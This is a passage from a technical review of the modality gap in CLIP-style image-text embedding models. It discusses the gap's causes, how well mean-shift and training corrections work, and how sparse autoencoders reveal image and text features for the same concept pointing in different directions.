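If the correct caption has the highest cosine, the loss is zero. If a wrong caption's cosine is 0.02 higher, the loss at a temperature of 0.01 is about 2. Halving all the differences between cosines doesn't change the ranking, but it reduces that loss to about 1. A model that can't eliminate its errors can therefore still reduce its loss by moving the cosines closer together. This is the same trade-off as in the globe example.

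Small differences between cosines don't require a gap, though, because a model that packed all its images and texts into a single cluster would have them too. The gap also arises because CLIP's loss pushes images away from texts but not from other images. The 2026 paper tested this by adding pairs from the same encoder to the comparisons, which reduced the distance on the digits from 0.75 to 0.09 at a temperature of 0.01.

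One of the paper's hypotheses is that the gap comes from the form of the loss "rather than being a byproduct of data idiosyncrasies, initialization, dimensionality or temperature". Its own results contradict the claim about temperature. They don't settle whether the data contributes, because the two encoders received different versions of each digit and neither had all the information in the other's input. The derivation also requires errors that training can't remove.

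### Captions leave most of the picture out

Missing information is an obvious source of such errors. A photograph of a cardinal might show its crest, the feeder, the snow and the time of day, while the caption reads "a visitor this morning". The photograph doesn't determine which details the caption will mention, so even a perfect image encoder can't predict the caption's embedding. Schrodi and colleagues call this information imbalance and argue that it is the main cause of the gap. Because the imbalance limits how close matching pairs can get, the model can reduce the loss further only by moving non-matching images and texts apart.

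They tested this on images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness, swelling and fractures. Each caption named the digit and between one and five of these attributes. The images stayed the same, and the gap shrank as the captions named more attributes. When the captions named all five, training closed a gap that had been large at initialisation. This is strong evidence against the view that starting in separate cones is enough to keep the modalities apart.

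The same pattern held on real captions. Schrodi and colleagues trained three CLIP models on Conceptual Captions 12M, one with whole captions, one with half of each caption and one with a quarter. The models with fuller captions had smaller gaps. Filtering CommonPool also narrowed the gap for every filter and pool size they tested. This is weaker evidence for their theory, because filtering removes wrong captions as well as incomplete ones.

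In another experiment, they continued training the whole-caption model on quarter captions, which made the correct answers harder to predict. They let one copy adjust its temperature and froze the temperature of the other. Both copies became similarly uncertain in their predictions, but the gap grew considerably more in the frozen copy. This supports the idea that a gap can substitute for a higher temperature. The result is compatible with Yaras and colleagues' finding that fixing the temperature narrows the gap, because they fixed it at high values. Here the temperature was frozen at about 0.0125, so the model's predictions could become less confident only through changes in the embeddings.

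Schrodi and colleagues also give a toy example in which a gap appears at the lowest loss. Two images and two captions lie on a circle, and each image occurs twice with its own caption and once with the other. A grid search found an optimum with matching pairs 84 degrees apart and mismatched pairs 126 degrees apart. At a temperature of 1, the difference between the cosines of these angles, about 0.69, gives each image's own caption a probability of two-thirds, matching the data. But placing each image on its own caption, with the two pairs 72 degrees apart, gives practically the same difference and no gap. The example therefore shows that a gap can occur at the optimum when pairing is imperfect, but not that it must.

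*The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) proposes a different reason for the gap. It measures how common a concept is by its "conformity", which correlates almost perfectly with an embedding's cosine to the mean. Images and texts have different distributions of conformity, and the two distributions match best when the clouds of image and text embeddings are positioned as they are in CLIP. This finding describes a trained model, so it can't establish whether the match causes the gap or results from it.

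### Which explanations fit together?

A large gap seems to occur only when the temperature is low and there are errors that training can't remove. With identical photographs, there was almost nothing to get wrong, and the distance was about 0.06. The distance was also small with real captions and a high temperature. In the 2026 analysis, OpenAI's CLIP was trained further on MSCOCO, and the final distance was 0.88 when the temperature was learned but 0.02 when it rose to 0.70 during training. The experiments used different data and networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

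On this reading, information imbalance and the contrastive loss cause the gap together. Incomplete captions produce errors, and a low temperature makes the penalty for them large. Because the loss pushes images away only from texts, and texts only from images, separating the two groups is an easy way to limit that penalty. The cone effect creates the initial separation. Mismatched pairs have the same effect as incomplete captions, since the loss is about the same whether a caption is wrong or too vague to identify its photograph.

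The stronger claims conflict. Fahim and colleagues consider the gap inherent to a contrastive loss with two encoders, while Schrodi and colleagues consider information imbalance the main factor. The evidence favours Schrodi and colleagues on the size of the gap, since the crops increased the distance more than fourfold under the same loss. But it gives some support to Fahim and colleagues on whether a classifier can tell images from texts, because the separation was perfect even without any imbalance.

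An offset that all text embeddings share does little harm to concept explanations. Adding a fixed vector c to every word's embedding adds the same number, x · c, to every word's dot product with an image embedding x, so the words' ranking stays the same. Subtracting c would restore the original dot products.

Missing information also changes what the image encoder learns to represent. Schrodi and colleagues trained five models on the digit images. The captions always named one property, different for each model, and one other chosen at random. Each model's image embeddings were biased towards the property its captions always named. Overall word frequency didn't explain this bias. Attributes occur more often than objects in the captions of LAION-2B, a set of about two billion web images, but most models still favour objects, which captions name more reliably when they appear in the image.

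If captions of cardinals rarely mention the crest, training does little to make the image encoder represent it. The word "crest" and a concept vector computed from photographs of crests may then both give poor scores, because both depend on the same image embedding. Photographs could still have an advantage if the embedding contains a faint trace of the crest in a direction that the word's vector misses. If there is no trace, changing the source of the concept vector won't help.

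## When does the gap change a result, and does closing it help?

Whether the modality gap changes a result depends on which scores a task compares. Zero-shot classification ranks several texts for one image, image search ranks several images for one text, and clustering compares images and texts together. Expanding the similarity score shows how the gap can affect each comparison, and experiments that shrink the gap measure its effect in practice.

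### The parts of a similarity score

Write each embedding as the mean of its modality plus a remainder, so that $x = \mu_x + \tilde{x}$ for an image and $y = \mu_y + \tilde{y}$ for a text. Their dot product then has four parts:

$$x\cdot y = \underbrace{\mu_x\cdot\mu_y}_{\text{shared term}} + \underbrace{\tilde{x}\cdot\mu_y}_{\text{image term}} + \underbrace{\mu_x\cdot\tilde{y}}_{\text{text term}} + \underbrace{\tilde{x}\cdot\tilde{y}}_{\text{match term}}$$

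The shared term is the same for every pair. The image term raises or lowers a photo's score with every text by the same amount, and the text term does the same for a text's score with every photo. Only the match term depends on the particular combination of photo and text.

When a program ranks texts for one image, the shared term and the image term cancel, which leaves the text term and the match term. When it compares one text's score across images, the image term and the match term remain. Some illustrative numbers show what can go wrong:

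| | shared | image | text | match | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cardinal photo, "crest" | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| cardinal photo, "feathers" | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| pigeon photo, "crest" | 0.16 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

For the cardinal photo, "feathers" scores higher than "crest" because "feathers" has the higher text term, even though "crest" has the higher match term. The pigeon photo also scores higher than the cardinal photo on "crest", because its image term raises its score for every word.

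A concept bottleneck model compares each word's score across images. For a given word, the shared term and the text term are constant, so the final layer can absorb them in its intercept. The image term varies from image to image and stays in the scores. Centring, which subtracts each modality's mean from its embeddings, leaves only the match term.

The length of the gap vector Δ enters only through the shared term:

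$$\mu_x\cdot\mu_y = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_x\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_y\rVert^2-\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\right)$$

If the two means keep their lengths, a longer gap vector lowers every image-text score by the same amount and changes neither kind of ranking. The direction of the gap matters more, because some texts and images lie further along it than others. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* instead splits the score along the direction in which images and texts together vary most. It too concludes that the effect of each part depends on what a task holds fixed and what it varies.

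### Is the gap orthogonal to the content?

The contribution of the gap to the text term is easy to isolate, since

$$\mu_x\cdot\tilde{y} = \mu_y\cdot\tilde{y} + \Delta\cdot\tilde{y}$$

The term $\mu_y\cdot\tilde{y}$ raises the scores of texts close to the average text, and it would remain even if the two means were equal. The gap can distort the ranking of texts only through $\Delta\cdot\tilde{y}$.

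According to *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026), Yuhui Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023 that the gap vector is orthogonal to the variation within each modality. If that is exactly true, $\Delta\cdot\tilde{y}$ is zero for every text and $\Delta\cdot\tilde{x}$ is zero for every image, so the gap can't cause a ranking error of either kind. Chowers and colleagues also give a reason to expect orthogonality. They prove that when training starts from two tight, distant clusters, it first shrinks each cluster's variation along the gap. Training then converges to an orthogonal gap under a further condition, which held approximately in the later stages of their simulations.

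They recomputed the angles for several models and datasets and found cosines near zero. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04 in absolute value. In OpenAI's CLIP, the gap vector has length 0.82 and a caption typically lies about 0.7 from the mean caption. With these lengths, a cosine of 0.044 would make $\Delta\cdot\tilde{y}$ about 0.025. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, a difference of that size changes the odds between two texts by a factor of 12.

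Chowers and colleagues acknowledge that the orthogonality is incomplete in practice. If the texts vary in every dimension, no direction is free of text variation, so the orthogonality can't be exact. The 1,000 class names of ImageNet could vary this way in a 512-dimensional space.

Orthogonality also determines the effect of rescaling the shifted embeddings to length one. Adding the same vector to every text embedding preserves the ranking of texts by dot product. But the shifted embeddings have different lengths unless the text embeddings all have the same dot product with the added vector, and dividing by different lengths can reorder the texts.

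### Moving the means together

The simplest correction shifts images and texts towards each other along the gap vector and then renormalises them:

$$x' = \frac{x-\alpha\Delta}{\lVert x-\alpha\Delta\rVert},\qquad y' = \frac{y+\alpha\Delta}{\lVert y+\alpha\Delta\rVert}$$

Liang and colleagues introduced this mean-shift correction and tried it on five classification tasks. The best gap was smaller than the original for two of them and larger for three:

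| Dataset | Accuracy, original gap | Accuracy, best gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 90.1% | 90.8% | larger |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 66.6% | 67.4% | smaller |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 54.1% | 56.5% | smaller |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.9% | 54.0% | larger |
| HatefulMemes | 58.0% | 58.1% | larger |

The table lists the best gap for each dataset, so choosing the best of several gaps could by itself explain gains this small, except perhaps on EuroSAT. In a separate test on photographs of faces, widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced the share of offensive labels for all seven racial groups (from 15.7% to 13.7% for white faces, for example). Too small a gap produced more crime-related labels, and too large a gap produced more non-human labels. These opposite errors suggest that the shift favours some texts over others.

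Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, explain why. Before renormalising, the shifted score is

$$(x-\alpha\Delta)\cdot(y+\alpha\Delta) = x\cdot y + \alpha\,x\cdot\Delta - \alpha\,y\cdot\Delta - \alpha^2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

For one image, only $-\alpha\,y\cdot\Delta$ adds a different amount for each class, and that amount doesn't depend on what the image shows. The correction makes the two means equal but not zero, so it changes the text term without removing it.

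Take a photograph with a cosine of 0.25 to the correct class and 0.24 to a wrong one. Suppose that the gap vector has a length of 0.82, as in CLIP, and a dot product of 0.315 with the photograph. At α = 0.5, the two means coincide before renormalising, and the scores change as follows (the dot products are illustrative):

| | Correct class | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| dot product with the gap vector | −0.34 | −0.37 |
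| original score | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| score after the shift | 0.409 | 0.414 |
| score after renormalising | 0.487 | 0.502 |

Both texts end up much closer to the image, so average alignment improves, but the prediction is now wrong. Renormalising makes the error worse because the wrong class has the shorter shifted vector, and dividing by its smaller norm raises its score more.

Sato and colleagues tested the correction on ten zero-shot datasets with a mid-sized version of CLIP, varying α from −0.5 to 0.5. The gap shrank steadily as α increased. Accuracy peaked near α = 0.1 and then fell, and at α = 0.5 it averaged 15.1 points below the original model. They call α = 0.5 "over-correction", although it only brings the two means together.

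The lost predictions went mostly to a few classes, a failure that Sato and colleagues call prediction-level hubness. They measured it with the Gini coefficient of the predicted classes, which is 0 if every class receives equally many predictions and approaches 1 if one class receives almost all of them. At the correction strengths with the lowest accuracy, 33,804 previously correct predictions across the ten datasets became wrong, and on average 67% of them went to the five most common wrong classes. At the best strengths, the correction fixed 3,487 predictions and made 1,556 correct ones wrong.

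The bonus $-y\cdot\Delta$ predicted which classes would become hubs. Its rank correlation with the number of predictions a class received averaged 0.74 and was positive on all ten datasets. If the gap were exactly orthogonal to the text variation, the bonus would be the same for every class and could not predict which ones become hubs.

In another test, Sato and colleagues subtracted the bonus from the corrected scores. This made predictions less concentrated and, on most datasets, recovered part of the lost accuracy. With raw dot products, it would recover all of the lost accuracy, because the subtraction leaves the original score plus amounts that are equal for all classes. The remaining loss must therefore come from renormalising.

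Larger encoders and more detailed prompts did not prevent the loss of accuracy. On the largest version of CLIP in the study, accuracy fell by an average of 10.5 points at α = 0.5 and by 22 points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, describing each class with five generated sentences raised the original accuracy slightly, to 63.5%, but the shift still reduced it to 46.3%. A scoring rule that penalises texts with many close images halved the average loss to 7.4 points.

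Centring avoids the class bonus that the shift creates, but it does not reliably improve accuracy. When applied to the original embeddings, its effect ranged from −4.2 points on a flower dataset to +4.1 points on EuroSAT, so the text term doesn't always hurt classification.

### Resistance to noise

A smaller gap can also make a ranking more stable without making it more accurate. Chowers and colleagues define robustness as the probability that an image's nearest text stays the same when noise is added to the text embeddings, so an image that is consistently matched to the wrong text counts as robust.

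Two texts, $y_1$ and $y_2$, are enough for the argument. Let $u$ be the image's position measured from their midpoint. The image is closer to $y_1$ if the score $(y_1-y_2)\cdot u$ is positive. Adding independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each entry of both texts changes their difference by some vector $\eta$. The score then changes by $\eta\cdot u$, which has variance $2\sigma^2\lVert u\rVert^2$. The proof assumes that the noise leaves the midpoint in place. If the gap is orthogonal to $y_1-y_2$, removing it shortens $u$ without changing the noise-free score, so the noise has less effect on the decision.

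As a rough estimate from the averages that Liang and colleagues measured in CLIP, removing a fully orthogonal gap would reduce the typical distance from an image to the mean text from 1.10 to 0.73, and so reduce the effect of the noise by about a third.

The benefit of closing the gap depends on how the program ranks the texts. Chowers and colleagues choose the nearest text by distance. If a program ranked texts by raw dot product instead, shifting all the text embeddings by the same vector would not reduce the effect of noise on the ranking.

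Because the real gap isn't fully orthogonal to the directions in which the texts vary, the method first removes the overlap from the gap vector, then moves the texts along what remains. When little remains, a looser version ignores the directions in which the texts vary least, which could reduce accuracy. This correction is more careful than the plain mean shift, which moves the embeddings along directions that distinguish one class from another.

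They tested the method on zero-shot classification and on A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. They added random noise to the text embeddings 100 times. Robustness to this noise rose as the gap closed and fell as it widened, while accuracy without noise stayed the same. Closing the gap also helped when they rounded the embeddings to a small number of values to save storage.

Rewording is a more realistic disturbance, and some models lose more than six points of accuracy when the caption template changes. Rewording violates the proof's assumptions, because a new template moves many texts in related directions, mostly within the space where texts already vary. Chowers and colleagues still found that closing the gap improved accuracy when they replaced the correct answers with rewordings and drew new wrong answers at random. The theory doesn't explain this gain, and because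 the wrong answers also changed, the test measures more than resistance to rewording.

### Clustering and mixed collections

The shared term no longer cancels when a task compares image-text scores with text-text scores. With the averages from OpenAI's CLIP, it is about 0.16 for an image and a text but 0.51 for two texts. When someone searches a mixed collection with a text query, the term therefore adds about 0.35 more to every text's score than to any image's. That difference is much larger than the few hundredths that separate good matches from bad ones.

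Grassucci and colleagues trained a model on MSCOCO with CLIP's usual loss and found that the nearest neighbours of a text query were all texts. In a model trained to have almost no gap, the neighbours included both texts and images.

Clustering has the same problem. If the mean image and mean text embeddings of a category differ by Δ, each lies half that distance from their joint centre, which adds $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/4$ to the average squared distance within the cluster. In OpenAI's CLIP this term is 0.17 for every category, so an algorithm that minimizes distances within clusters may separate images from texts before it separates birds from boats.

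Grassucci and colleagues added two terms to the contrastive loss to close the gap during training. One pulls each image towards its caption, and the other spreads the midpoints of these pairs over the sphere so that the embeddings don't collapse. The table compares the results with those from CLIP's usual loss and from the same loss at a fixed temperature. V-Measure scores how well clusters match the true categories, from 0 to 100. Recall at 1 is the percentage of queries for which the correct item ranks first.

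| Data | Training loss | Distance between means | Recall at 1 | V-Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | CLIP, learned temperature | 0.47 | 74.6 | 13.0 |
| MSCOCO | CLIP, fixed temperature | 0.12 | 73.2 | 13.0 |
| MSCOCO | Grassucci and colleagues' loss | 0.03 | 70.3 | 23.6 |
| MSR-VTT (video, audio and text) | CLIP, learned temperature | 0.29 | 34.2 | 23.3 |
| MSR-VTT (video, audio and text) | CLIP, fixed temperature | 0.19 | 34.8 | 31.3 |
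| MSR-VTT (video, audio and text) | Grassucci and colleagues' loss | 0.07 | 32.8 | 32.1 |

The new loss improved clustering on both datasets. Recall fell by 4.3 points on MSCOCO and 1.4 on MSR-VTT, although Grassucci and colleagues say the loss does not compromise retrieval. Recall rose slightly on two simpler datasets.

The distance between means doesn't explain the clustering results by itself. On MSCOCO, fixing the temperature removed three-quarters of the gap but left V-Measure unchanged, while the new loss nearly doubled V-Measure. The new loss also brings each image closer to its own caption, which could be the more important change. A more direct test shifted the embeddings of a trained MSR-VTT model without retraining it. Closing the gap completely raised V-Measure by 17.5 points and hardly affected retrieval, which supports the view that the gap matters for clustering in particular.

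### Training methods that shrink the gap

Training can reduce the gap without the accuracy loss that follows a large mean shift. Sato and colleagues examined CLIPRefine, which trains an existing CLIP model further to align its modalities. At its best checkpoint, it corrected 6,430 wrong predictions and made 3,547 correct ones wrong, and predictions did not become more concentrated. AlignCLIP, which builds alignment into the original training, also reduced the gap while maintaining or improving accuracy, but it uses a different image encoder, so the comparison is less controlled. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* describes a method that reduced the gap and improved zero-shot accuracy by adding loss terms that pull matching pairs together and spread embeddings evenly.

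None of these results shows that the smaller gap caused the improvement, because retraining changes the match terms as well. *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations* (Gupta, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) provides a more informative comparison, with a model that received similar training but kept its gap.

They trained small networks, called adapters, on top of two frozen pretrained models, FLAVA for images and text and a version of CLAP for audio and text. The ordinary adapters place embeddings on a sphere and compare them by cosine similarity. The new adapters use a softmax function to turn each embedding into non-negative numbers that sum to one, which places it on a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. The similarity score is minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of two embeddings. Both modalities have to divide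 the same total among the same entries, which leaves their embeddings much less room to separate.

The table shows the results for FLAVA on MSCOCO. The relative gap is the distance between the means divided by the typical spread within each modality. Retrieval scores run from 0 to 1. ReTreever is a more elaborate simplex adapter.

| Adapter | Distance between means | Relative gap | Text-to-image retrieval | Image-to-text retrieval |
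|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.810 | 1.00 | 0.630 | 0.529 |
| linear | 0.647 | 0.73 | 0.711 | 0.644 |
| linear with softmax | 0.021 | 0.48 | 0.691 | 0.593 |
| ReTreever | 0.007 | 0.22 | 0.694 | 0.613 |

Gupta and colleagues report that the simplex reduces the distance between means by 97–99% across five datasets. Much of that reduction may be a change of scale. By their formula, two points drawn uniformly from a simplex with 1,024 entries are typically about 0.04 apart, whereas two random unit vectors are about 1.41 apart. Adding the softmax to the linear adapter reduced the distance between means by 97%, but reduced the relative gap, which corrects for scale, by only 35%.

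The plain linear adapter retrieved images and captions best, despite keeping a gap of 0.647. The improvement over the frozen model therefore came from the extra training, and closing most of the remaining gap made retrieval slightly worse. On the audio datasets, the simplex versions sometimes did a little better. These mixed results agree with the algebra, which gives no reason to expect that bringing the means closer will by itself improve either ranking.

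The connection between the gap and accuracy is also weak in the grid of encoders that Char and colleagues trained, where zero-shot performance did not improve steadily as the gap shrank. They conclude that the gap may not be enough to explain that performance.

The size of the gap matters most for clustering and for searches that mix images and texts, because those tasks compare scores within a modality with scores across modalities. Naming a concept means ranking words for one vector, so the length of the gap vector is a poor measure of how reliable the names are. The spread of $\Delta\cdot\tilde{y}$ over the candidate words would be a better measure, because it shows how much the gap raises some words' scores relative to others, and it is just as easy to compute.

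## Do an image feature and a text feature for the same concept point the same way?

A photograph of a baseball game and the caption "a baseball game" have different embeddings, and a constant offset between images and texts may not be the only reason. Write each embedding as the mean of its modality plus a sum of features, where each feature is a direction for one concept and its activation is the amount of that concept present:

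$$x = \mu_x + \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i, \qquad y = \mu_y + \sum_i w_i\,\psi_i$$

The means $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ can differ, and this difference is the constant offset. The activations $z_i$ and $w_i$ can differ because the caption leaves out the crowd and the grass. The directions $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ can also differ, so that "baseball" has one vector in images and another in texts. Subtracting the means removes the offset, and fuller captions would supply the missing content, but neither would correct a difference in direction. Such a difference would be a serious problem for text-defined concepts, because the word's vector would be the wrong one for scoring images.

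Matched pairs lie further apart than the offset explains, but missing content alone could cause this. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the embeddings to isolate the directions.

### Most features fire for one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on image and text embeddings together. They studied CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, a model that learns by predicting the next piece of its input, using 600,000 embeddings from MSCOCO. For each feature they computed a modality score, the share of its average activation that comes from images:

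$$\text{modality score}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[z_i]}$$

In all four models, most features scored close to 0 (texts only) or 1 (images only). Weighting the features by their average activation made the pattern stronger, with almost all of the activation in single-modality features. In this pattern, known as modality split, a concept activates one feature when it appears in a photograph and another when it appears in a caption.

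Papadimitriou and colleagues found that most SAE features fired for only one modality. Separate image and text directions for each concept would explain this, but so might a constant offset between image and text embeddings. When they tested how well each feature's direction could tell images from texts, many directions did little better than chance. They attribute this mismatch to the SAE's sparsity step, which keeps only the highest scores for each input. Suppose a surfboard feature needs a score of 0.20 to survive this step, and a surfboard contributes 0.19 in either modality. If the mean image embedding adds 0.03 and the mean text embedding subtracts 0.03, the photograph scores 0.22 and the caption 0.16. The feature then fires only for photographs, although surfboards have the same direction in both modalities.

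The means may also explain many of the most active single-modality features. In Papadimitriou and colleagues' equations, the SAE reconstructs an embedding from features without adding a constant. In OpenAI's CLIP, the mean accounts for about half of the average squared length of an embedding. An SAE without a constant has to use features to reconstruct the two means, and those features would be very active and specific to one modality. This fits their finding that the directions that best separate images from texts generally belong to very active features.

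To find connections between the two groups of features, Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced the bridge score. For an image feature i and a text feature j with directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, it is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\right]\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The first factor is an expectation over matched images and captions, so it is large when the two features are active together. The second factor is the cosine between their directions. High scores linked an image feature for surfboards to a cluster of text features for related descriptions. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that pairs of single-modality features can connect images with texts.

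The bridge score is useful for finding related features, but it can't show whether the image and text directions for one concept agree, because it gives higher scores to pairs whose directions agree. It also uses raw products instead of correlations, so two features that were always active and encoded only the image and text means would get a high score, since those means have a cosine of about 0.3 in CLIP.

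### How far apart are matched features?

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on images and another on texts, so the two modalities didn't compete for features. Each SAE had 8,192 features, eight of which could be active for any input. To find corresponding features, they correlated the activations of every image feature with those of every text feature over matched MSCOCO pairs. They then measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the directions of corresponding features.

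In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine distance of 0.42, or about 55 degrees between their directions. A pair for policemen had a cosine distance of 0.50, or 60 degrees. Lee and colleagues call this difference in direction cross-modal feature heterogeneity, and they also found it in MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2, and in larger versions of all four models. Pairs with higher correlations tended to have smaller distances, but even at correlations of 0.8 or more the distances did not concentrate near zero.

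The matched directions are still much closer than chance. The baseball pair's cosine is 0.58, compared with about 0.04 for typical random directions.

Lee and colleagues suggest that training aligns some concepts better than others. A concept contributes to the similarity of matched pairs in proportion to its average squared activation, so training should align frequent concepts more strongly. If so, a bird's crest, which captions rarely mention, would be among the worst-aligned concepts.

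However, a high correlation doesn't prove that two features represent the same concept. A correlation of 0.67 means either feature's activation predicts only 45% of the variance in the other's. The image feature might respond to a baseball field and the text feature to the word "bat". These would fire together on MSCOCO, but there would be no reason for their directions to match. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that co-activation may be a less accurate guide when the pairs are noisy or weakly aligned.

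SAE features also vary between training runs. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings and paired their features to maximize the agreement between their directions. The average cosine was 0.16 over all 4,096 features, but 0.92 over the 512 most active, which accounted for about 99% of the activation. The unstable features were rare ones, such as one for yaks.

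Retraining would therefore explain a distance of about 0.08 for a very active feature, far less than 0.42, but it could explain the whole distance for a rare feature. A good control would be to train two SAEs on the same images, match their features by co-activation and measure the distances in the same way. Lee and colleagues do not report this control.

The offset could also leak into the feature directions. If an SAE's bias terms do not absorb the mean embedding, the features have to carry it. Suppose that baseball has the same direction c in both modalities, but the image feature also contains an amount a of a perpendicular direction along the gap, and the text feature contains the same amount with the opposite sign. The cosine between the two features is then

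$$\frac{1-a^2}{1+a^2}$$

This equals 0.58 when a is about 0.52, so a gap component about half as long as the shared one would be enough to produce the baseball result. Lee and colleagues used bias terms in their experiments, but they don't report whether the biases absorbed the means, and they don't describe subtracting the means before training. One could test this by removing the part of each feature that lies along the gap vector and recomputing the cosines, which would take little compute.

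Their theoretical link to the modality gap is also inconclusive. They prove that if matched pairs have an average cosine below 1, at least one concept must have different directions in images and texts. But the proof assumes that there is no offset and that a caption contains exactly the same concepts as its image. Without those assumptions, different means or an incomplete caption could also lower the cosine.

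In *COMET*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared audio and text directions without using SAEs. They studied CLAP, which is trained like CLIP but on sounds and their descriptions. They subtracted each modality's mean to remove the offset, then found pairs of directions, one for audio and one for text, ranked by covariance, or how strongly the two vary together. The covariance fell almost to zero within the first 100 pairs. Over the same range, the cosine between paired directions rose briefly and then dropped sharply.

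Zhu and colleagues conclude that the means explain only part of the gap. But the low cosines among the later pairs are weak evidence about concepts. When the covariance is almost zero, the two directions share little content, so there is little reason to expect them to point the same way.

### Why a shared SAE splits a concept in two

If the two directions for baseball really do differ, an SAE trained on both modalities has a reason to keep them separate. Let ρ be the cosine between the image direction φ and the text direction ψ. The best single direction for both lies halfway between them:

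$$m = \frac{\phi+\psi}{\lVert\phi+\psi\rVert}, \qquad (\phi\cdot m)^2 = (\psi\cdot m)^2 = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

A reconstruction along m therefore loses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of each feature's squared length. For baseball this is (1 − 0.58)/2, or 21%. The alternatives compare as follows:

| Directions in the dictionary | Loss for the image feature | Loss for the text feature |
|---|---|---|
| one for images and one for texts | 0% | 0% |
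| one merged direction | 21% | 21% |
| the image direction only | 0% | 66% |

Lee and colleagues prove that when features are very sparse and the dictionary is large enough to include every direction, giving each direction its own feature minimises the reconstruction error. Using the same feature for the photograph and the word would therefore not reduce the SAE's error any further.

An SAE with a smaller dictionary has to merge some directions, and it merges those that are close together, regardless of what they mean. Suppose the image features for baseball and softball have a cosine of 0.8. Merging them loses only 10% of each, so the SAE would merge them before it merged the image and text features for baseball. Making the dictionary smaller is therefore an unreliable way to reunite a split concept.

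### Matching after training or sharing during it

Lee and colleagues match image and text concepts after training. They take the correlations between the features of the two separate SAEs and find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. They then renumber the text features so that each has the same number as its image partner, without changing the features' directions. This alignment makes it possible to compare an image and a text by their activations, even though each modality keeps its own dictionary.

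The alternative is to train one SAE to use the same features for both modalities. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, add a group-sparse loss for each matched image and text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{gs}(z,w) = \sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}$$

If an image and its caption each activate a different feature with strength 1, the loss is 2. If they activate the same feature, the loss is √2, or about 1.41, so sharing a feature lowers the loss. The method also randomly masks features during training to encourage matched inputs to use the same ones. It subtracts a separate learned bias for each modality, so the model can absorb the offset between modalities before extracting concepts.

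Kaushik and colleagues also prove that any fully split dictionary can be changed into one in which every matched pair shares a feature, provided that matched embeddings have positive cosines. The construction adds at most one new feature per pair, which could mean roughly 2.8 million extra features for the dataset that Lee and colleagues used. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a compact dictionary of shared, meaningful concepts exists.

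Dhimoïla and colleagues assume that a truly shared concept has the same average squared activation in images and in texts, which they call the Iso-Energy assumption. Their training loss encourages an image and its caption to have similar patterns of activation. The loss is stricter than the assumption, because a feature that fired for photographs of dogs and captions about cats could still satisfy the assumption. The assumption may also exclude shared concepts that captions rarely mention. A crest is visible in most photographs of cardinals but absent from most captions, so its average activation would be higher for images even if its direction were the same in both.

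Lee and colleagues compared these approaches on CLIP embeddings from Conceptual Captions 3M, with the same total number of parameters in each. They used the SAE activations to match MSCOCO images with captions and to classify ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Reconstruction error, MSCOCO | Image-to-text recall at 1 | Text-to-image recall at 1 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
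| shared SAE, Iso-Energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| shared SAE, group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

Matching the features afterwards more than doubled the best retrieval score of the other methods and left the reconstruction error unchanged, since renumbering features doesn't alter their directions. The separate SAEs reconstructed embeddings only slightly better than the ordinary shared SAE, as expected if the shared one was already storing most concepts twice. The group-sparse loss increased the reconstruction error by about 17% but gave the highest ImageNet accuracy.

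The advantage of post-hoc alignment depends on the model and settings. On a larger OpenCLIP model, its image-to-text recall was 27.4%, compared with 27.1% for the Iso-Energy loss, a difference well within the variation between runs. Its ImageNet accuracy was 42.4%, below the 50.9% of the ordinary shared SAE and the 53.9% of the group-sparse version. On the original model, with 64 active features per input instead of 32, the group-sparse version scored slightly higher than post-hoc alignment on image-to-text recall (11.8% to 11.2%) and much higher on ImageNet accuracy (33.0% to 19.3%).

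One-to-one matching may explain some of these losses. The surfboard example suggests that one image feature can correspond to several text features, and one-to-one matching keeps only one of them.

The comparison may also be unfair to the rival methods. Lee and colleagues describe their baselines as a shared SAE with an extra loss and don't mention the masking or separate biases that Kaushik and colleagues used. Dhimoïla and colleagues used a different type of SAE, which picks features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained.

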